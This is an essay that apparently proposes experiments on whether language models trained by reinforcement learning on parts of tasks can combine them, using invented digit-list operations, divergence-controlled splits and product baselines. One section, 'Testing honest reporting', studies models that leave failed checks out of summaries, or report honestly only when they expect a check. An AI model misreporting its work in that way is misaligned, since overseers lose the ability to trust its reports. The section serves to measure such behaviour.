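If one copy of a model is trained on whole tasks and another on their parts, the first may do better because it learned to join steps, because it got more training, or because training on single steps taught the second to stop early. A single experiment could separate these explanations if researchers controlled which skills and combinations the model had already seen and how much training each copy got. They would also need a good estimate of how well the model should do on whole tasks, given only how well it does on the parts.

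### Skills the model cannot have met before

The experiment needs invented skills like the string functions of Yuan and colleagues, but those functions have some weaknesses. The 25 functions include three pairs that compute the same thing by different methods. For example, one function rotates a string by slicing it and another by moving one character at a time. If the model practises combining one function of a pair and researchers test it on the other, the tested function isn't entirely new. Another function reverses word order, which leaves a one-word string unchanged. Some combinations also include a step that makes no difference, such as reversing a string before sorting its characters.

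The experiment could instead use 24 invented operations on lists of five digits. Digits avoid the shifting tokens that Rahmani found make string functions harder. Suppose `op_7` reverses the list, while `op_12` adds the first digit to each of the others and keeps only the last digit of each sum. To work out `op_7(op_12(4 1 9 2 3))`, the model first applies `op_12` to get 4 5 3 6 7, then applies `op_7` to get 7 6 3 5 4. Applying the operations in the opposite order would give 3 5 2 4 7.

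Before using a problem, a program would recompute the answer with each operation left out in turn, and discard the problem if the answer stayed the same. It would also discard any pair of operations that a single operation can replace, because Ma and Anand found that models learn very little about combining operations from such pairs.

An open model would then learn the operations as Yuan and colleagues' model did, from its own correct solutions with the definitions removed. This stage should include all 24 operations. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, leaving four functions out of supervised training lowered later success on new three-function problems from 55% to 36%, even though the reinforcement learning that followed used every function. The stage should end when the model gets each operation right about 90% of the time, so that the model can still improve with further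 practice.

Half of the teaching examples would contain two unrelated questions, to keep the model from learning to stop after one operation. The researchers would also give the original model some nested problems with the definitions in the prompt, to see whether it could already combine operations.

### Keeping the parts alike and the combinations different

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state a minimum condition for a fair test. No combination may appear in both training and test, but every skill and every rule for joining skills in the test must also appear in training. A split that meets this condition can still mislead if an operation is common in the test but rare in training, because the model may fail simply from having had little training on it.

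In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each of which the model must translate into a database query that would answer it. A program generates every question by applying a series of rules, so the researchers know which rules produced it. They call the rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds, and they choose training and test sets with similar atoms but different compounds.

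To measure the difference between the two sets, they use the Chernoff coefficient:

C = sum over all k of p_k^α × q_k^(1 − α)

divergence = 1 − C

Here p_k is the share of atom or compound k in the training set and q_k is its share in the test set. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound appears in training matters much more than how often it appears.

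A small example, adapted from theirs, has two verbs and two forms of question:

| Combination | Training set (%) | Test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Who directed …?" | 45 | 5 |
| "Did … produce …?" | 45 | 5 |
| "Who produced …?" | 5 | 45 |
| "Did … direct …?" | 5 | 45 |

Each verb and each form makes up half of both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. For the compounds,

C = 2 × (0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) + 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) ≈ 0.85

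and the divergence is only 0.15. Although 90% of the test consists of combinations that are rare in training, the measure treats them as mostly familiar, because a few examples may be enough to learn from. If the training set contained only "Who directed" and "Did … produce" questions and the test set only the other two kinds, the divergence would be 1.

In CFQ, compounds also include larger combinations, and Keysers and colleagues give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one. Their program starts with empty training and test sets and adds one question at a time, choosing the question that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to escape a dead end. The hardest splits keep the atom divergence at or below 0.02. Google Research's summary of the work, *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, reports that their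 compound divergence is about 0.7, the highest the researchers could achieve.

Three kinds of network, trained from scratch, translated 97% to 99% of questions correctly on a random split and 15% to 19% on the hardest splits. Across splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy well (R² between 0.81 and 0.88), while differences in length predicted it poorly (R² between 0.11 and 0.22).

Pretrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters do far better. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two of them on the same hard splits, where they averaged 79% and 81%. Reinforcement learning added two or three points. Pretraining may have included similar queries, or even CFQ itself, since the dataset has been public for years. The same models managed only 12% to 23% on a split of SCAN whose test problems need longer outputs than the training problems, so a model that handles new combinations well can still do poorly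 when outputs get longer. CFQ's hard splits don't fully separate these two difficulties, because their training queries are on average only 73% to 84% as long as their test queries.

### A separate test for each kind of transfer

Researchers can set the divergences exactly by using invented operations. In training, sixteen "paired" operations would appear in nested problems, while the other eight, called "solo", would appear only on their own.

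The sixteen operations form 240 ordered pairs. Training would use 112, with each operation coming first in seven pairs and second in seven. The test would use the other 128, with each operation coming first in eight and second in eight. The atom divergence is then 0 and the compound divergence 1. Balancing the positions matters because Ye and colleagues' model could use some facts as a first step but not as a second. The training pairs also have to connect all the operations to one another, as Redhardt and colleagues found in their experiments.

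The test would have five parts:

- practised pairs with new lists of digits, to confirm that the training worked;
- new pairs of paired operations;
- pairs of solo operations;
- chains of three to six paired operations;
- branching problems, in which two paired operations work on the same list and the model adds the two results digit by digit.

The chains test whether the model's skills transfer to longer problems, and the branching problems test whether they transfer to a different structure. A branching problem has three steps, counting the addition, so it should be compared with a three-step chain. The model would learn addition separately, as it would the other skills. Every list has five digits, so individual steps don't get harder as the chains get longer.

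A test for transfer has to keep even very simple branching problems out of training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* describes an experiment in which removing one way of routing results between functions from the reinforcement-learning problems made the model do worse on new problems that needed it. Putting back short problems with that routing recovered most of the lost performance, and helped more than putting back longer ones.

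Researchers also need problems for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Keysers and colleagues recommend taking these from a random split of the training data. Choosing the settings that work best on new pairs would leak information about the test.

### Five copies of one model

The test uses five copies of a model that has already learned the single operations. One copy gets no further training. The other four are trained with reinforcement learning, one each on parts, wholes, an equal mixture of both, and parts with a few wholes added.

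The program would make the parts by cutting up the nested problems. From `op_7(op_12(4 1 9 2 3))`, it would make one question about applying `op_12` to 4 1 9 2 3 and another about applying `op_7` to 4 5 3 6 7. Each training problem for the parts copy would pair two such questions from different nested problems, and the model would earn a reward only if it answered both correctly. Every copy would also practise the same small number of separate questions about the solo operations.

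The copy trained on parts and the copy trained on wholes then perform the same operations on the same lists, in problems of about the same length. The copy trained on wholes also has to produce the second list itself. If it does better on nested problems, poor coverage or longer problems can't easily explain the difference.

Comparing the parts copy with the untouched copy shows how much getting better at single steps helps with whole problems. The mixture shows whether a developer can replace half of the expensive whole problems with cheap parts without hurting performance. In the last copy, 2% of the problems would be wholes, built from only 16 of the 112 training pairs. If this copy nearly matches the wholes copy, even on solo operations, a little practice on wholes is enough for the model to show a general ability. The early test with definitions in the prompt would help show whether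 the model already had that ability before training.

Equal practice is hard to arrange. He and colleagues matched the number of updates, problems and attempts, but not the number of operations or the amount of text. The copies can also get different amounts of training signal from their rewards. If the parts copy reaches 98% on each operation, it answers both questions correctly 96% of the time, and about half of its groups of 16 attempts are all correct and give GRPO no signal. A copy that solves 55% of its nested problems gets a signal from nearly every group. Yuan and colleagues discarded groups whose attempts were all right or all wrong. This evens out the number of useful groups, but the copy with easier problems then generates more text for each update.

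No single schedule equalises every measure of practice, so the researchers would save each copy regularly and compare the copies three times: after equal numbers of updates, of generated tokens, and of rewarded attempts in groups that gave a signal. If an advantage appears in all three comparisons, unequal practice is unlikely to explain it.

Saving the model regularly during training also guards against testing it only at an unlucky moment. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on single problems from GSM8K. Its score on linked pairs of problems rose for about 100 steps but had dropped by step 400, while its score on single problems kept improving.

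Each kind of training should be run at least five times, with a different choice of eight solo operations each time, because any one set might happen to be harder than the remaining operations.

### Measuring the composition gap

If the model gets each of two operations right 90% of the time, the product baseline for the pair is 81%. If it then scores 55% on nested problems, the composition gap is 26 points.

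Hosseini and colleagues' test of school mathematics is a useful precedent. In the first problem of one pair, there are 27 unicorns, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The number of female unicorns in the Highlands, X, is therefore 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker holds X cubic inches. It is a quarter the size of Zack's locker, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's holds 48 cubic inches.

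Hosseini and colleagues used three sets of 1,200 questions: original problems, problems with one number changed, and linked pairs. Their baseline is the score on the original problems multiplied by the score on the changed ones. This avoids a weakness in Motwani and colleagues' experiment, where awkward new numbers might explain part of the difficulty. To check that the changed problems made sense, Hosseini and colleagues had two leading models write 16 solutions to each. They then inspected the problems on which fewer than four solutions agreed with the expected answer, which were about a quarter of the total.

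Most models of the time scored below the baseline, and the gap was 2 to 12 times as large in cheaper models as in more expensive ones from the same family. *AgentCoMa* (2025), whose questions combine a commonsense step with a mathematical one, later reported an average score of 51% and an average gap of 29 points. The gap was as large for models trained to reason as for the others.

Hosseini and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. They compared how often a model solved the first problem alone and as part of a pair. Some models did worse in the pair, often because the extra text distracted them and they overlooked a word such as "each". They then looked only at pairs in which the model had solved the first problem. Many models still did worse on the second problem than they did on it alone. An unrelated first problem caused little trouble, so the main difficulty was using the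 earlier answer. The same checks would work for lists of digits.

Suppose the copy that scores 55% gets the inner operation right 85% of the time, and gets the outer one right in 65% of those cases. Compared with the usual 90% for each operation, accuracy has fallen by 5 points on the inner one and 25 points on the outer one, so most of the gap comes from the outer operation.

All these scores have a margin of error. For a score s on n problems, the 95% margin is about

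1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

With 400 problems and a score of 55%, the margin of error is about 5 points. The baseline is uncertain too, so if each of the two 90% scores also comes from 400 problems, the margin on the 26-point gap is about 6 points. With 50 problems, the most that *OMEGA* used for a combined test, the margin on a score of 55% would be 14 points. Because a program writes the problems, the researchers can use about 2,400 per test, which reduces the margin on that score to 2 points. More problems don't reduce the differences between training runs, so the researchers also have to report how much the five runs vary.

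Errors on the two operations may also be related, for example if both are harder on lists with repeated digits. To allow for this, the researchers can test the model on each step of every nested problem separately, using the exact lists involved, and use the share of problems where it gets both steps right instead of the product of the two accuracies. *AgentCoMa* similarly sorted failures by which steps the model could do alone, and found that in most of them the model could do both.

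### What to measure before training

Qu proposes predicting the effect of reinforcement learning from several measurements made before it begins. Researchers first need correct solutions from a source other than the model to be trained, such as people, a stronger model or a program. They then divide each solution into the skills it uses, and consider every reasonable division if there are several.

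They then sample many attempts at each whole problem to estimate full-solution support. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a random sample of the successes, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. This risk is small for five-digit answers, since 64 blind guesses would include the right one only about 0.06% of the time.

If the untouched copy never solves a nested problem, the wholes copy may earn no rewards, which would look like a failure to learn how to combine parts. The researchers should therefore estimate support on the training problems, since Qu's Gemma model solved a few of those and none of the test problems. If support is near zero, they could first show every copy the same few worked examples of nested problems. The parts copy would then have seen some whole problems, but the comparison would still be fair.

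Qu measures primitive coverage as the lowest success rate among the skills a problem needs, because one unreliable skill can spoil the whole solution. A model with rates of 99%, 97% and 60% has a coverage of 60%. But the minimum is sensitive to chance. If a problem needs ten skills that each succeed 90% of the time, and researchers test each skill 20 times, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 80%. Qu therefore recommends reporting averages as well.

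The handoff curve shows where in a solution the trouble lies. Researchers give the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measure H(t), the chance that it completes the rest. H(0) is its success rate without help. Qu defines a composition gap at each point as

G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

This differs from the gap below the product baseline, and a large value can be misleading. The curve rises even for a model that has no trouble joining steps, because it has fewer steps left to complete. The table shows this rise for a chain of four operations that each succeed 90% of the time. It also includes two hypothetical models that both solve 12% of the chains unaided.

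| Correct steps supplied | Expected from the parts (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 73 | 70 | 14 |
| 2 | 81 | 80 | 17 |
| 3 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

With three steps supplied, G is 24 points for the model that joins steps perfectly, 77 for Model A and 76 for Model B. The full curves show more than this. Model A has trouble getting started and then does about as well as its performance on the separate steps would predict, while Model B gets stuck at the third step, perhaps because it misreads which operation comes next. Researchers can investigate further by varying the help, for example by supplying only the current list or by also naming the next operation.

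Qu classifies problems using thresholds for support and coverage, and asks researchers to choose the thresholds before training and check whether other values would change the result. There is no established way to choose the thresholds yet.

When a model solves full problems but fails the tests of their parts, Qu suggests reading the successful solutions. If the solutions use skills other than the expected ones, the researchers divided the problem wrongly and should test the skills the model uses. If the solutions use the expected skills, the tests of the parts are flawed. If the reasoning doesn't support the answer, the model has probably found a shortcut, and its success is unlikely to carry over to new problems.

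### Scores that are too high, too low or affected by the format

A test can't distinguish the copies if they all score near 0% or near 100%. For one set of *OMEGA* tasks, Sun and colleagues chose training problems that the original model solved less than half the time, which left room for improvement. Here, a short pilot could find chain lengths that the untouched copy solves sometimes but not usually. Percentage points are a poor way to compare tests of different difficulty, because a rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while a rise from 10% to 15% removes only about 6% of them.

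The required answer format can itself cause errors. In preliminary trials, He and colleagues found that their model gave fewer correct answers when it had to use a strict machine-readable format or report every intermediate result. Asking only for the final list is therefore safer for the main score. A program can search the model's ordinary reasoning for the intermediate lists to find where a chain went wrong.

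### Testing honest reporting

The same design can test conduct, such as whether a model that honestly reports failures on short tasks also does so after long ones. A part could be to run one check on a program and report the result, while a whole could be to run twenty checks, three of which fail, and write a summary. Researchers would leave one of the five copies untrained and reward the other four on the corresponding tasks.

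If the model reports a single failure 98% of the time, the product baseline for reporting all three is 94%. This assumes that the omissions are independent, which is doubtful because a model that omits one failure may well omit the others. If the omissions always occurred together, the expected rate would be 98%, so the baseline lies between 94% and 98%. A measured rate of 70% would be far below that range.

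The model might also have left out a failure because it forgot it. To test this, the researchers could ask the model directly, in a copy of the same session, which checks failed. If it answers correctly, forgetting is a poor explanation for the omission. They would also compare tasks in which admitting a failure forfeits the reward with tasks in which it doesn't affect the reward, since honest reports are easier to get when there is no penalty for them.

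Researchers should test length separately by increasing the number of checks while keeping the subject and the number of failures constant. They would leave some kinds of failure, such as a missing file or a tool that returns impossible values, out of the combined training tasks, as with the solo operations. They should also vary how obvious it is that anyone will check the summary, because a model may report honestly only when it expects a check.

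### Testing software work

Researchers have less control when they test on real software. To reduce the risk that the model remembers the repair, they can use faults reported after its training ended, in projects that the training tasks don't use. Nobody has a complete list of the skills that a repair needs, but researchers can label each fault by its type, the libraries involved and the kind of change required. They can then apply Keysers and colleagues' method to these labels, keeping the share of each label similar in the training and test sets while changing how the labels combine.

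Each part should be tested from a realistic starting point. To measure editing, for example, researchers would give the model the right file and the results of a real search. If the model finds the right file for 70% of faults and repairs 60% of faults when given the file, the baseline for the full task is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Both rates should come from the same faults, because a fault that is hard to find may also be hard to repair.

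For a handoff curve, an agent could take over a recorded session after the search, the plan or the first edit. Another model's session may be in an unfamiliar style, which could lower the agent's score for reasons unrelated to the task. The agent's own successful sessions avoid this problem, but they exist only for faults it can already sometimes repair. The supply of real faults is also limited. With 500 faults and a score of 40%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so small differences between copies will be hard to detect.

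### What each view predicts

The two most informative tests use new pairs of paired operations and pairs of solo operations. If mastering the parts is enough, every copy should score close to its own product baseline on both tests, and the copies should differ only in how well they perform the single operations. Repeating the experiment with small models trained from scratch would show how much the results depend on combinations that appeared in the pretraining data.

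The other two views both predict that the parts copy will fall well short of its baseline, but they differ on the eight solo operations, which appear in no training combination. If combining is a general skill, a copy that practises it on the other sixteen operations should be able to use it on these eight. If the model matches patterns in Chang and colleagues' sense, it should fail on the solo operations, however well it does on new pairs of the other sixteen.

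A result could fall between these predictions, as when Shin and colleagues' model combined unpractised commands about half as well as practised ones. A smaller drop from paired to solo operations would then show that the learned skill is more general.

| Copy | Mastering the parts is enough | Combining must be trained | Models match familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Near its baseline on both tests | Well below its baseline on both | Well below its baseline on both |
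| Parts only | Near its baseline on both, with higher scores as the single operations improve | Still well below its baseline on both, even as the single operations improve | Still well below its baseline on both |
| Wholes only | No closer to its baseline than the parts copy | Near its baseline on both | Near its baseline on new pairs if the training pairs support enough swaps, but well below it on solo operations |
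| Equal mixture | About the same as the parts copy | About the same as the wholes copy | Like the wholes copy, but weaker if fewer examples support each swap |
| Parts and a few wholes | About the same as the parts copy | Most of the wholes copy's gain, including on solo operations | Small gains on pairs that resemble the few wholes, and none on solo operations |
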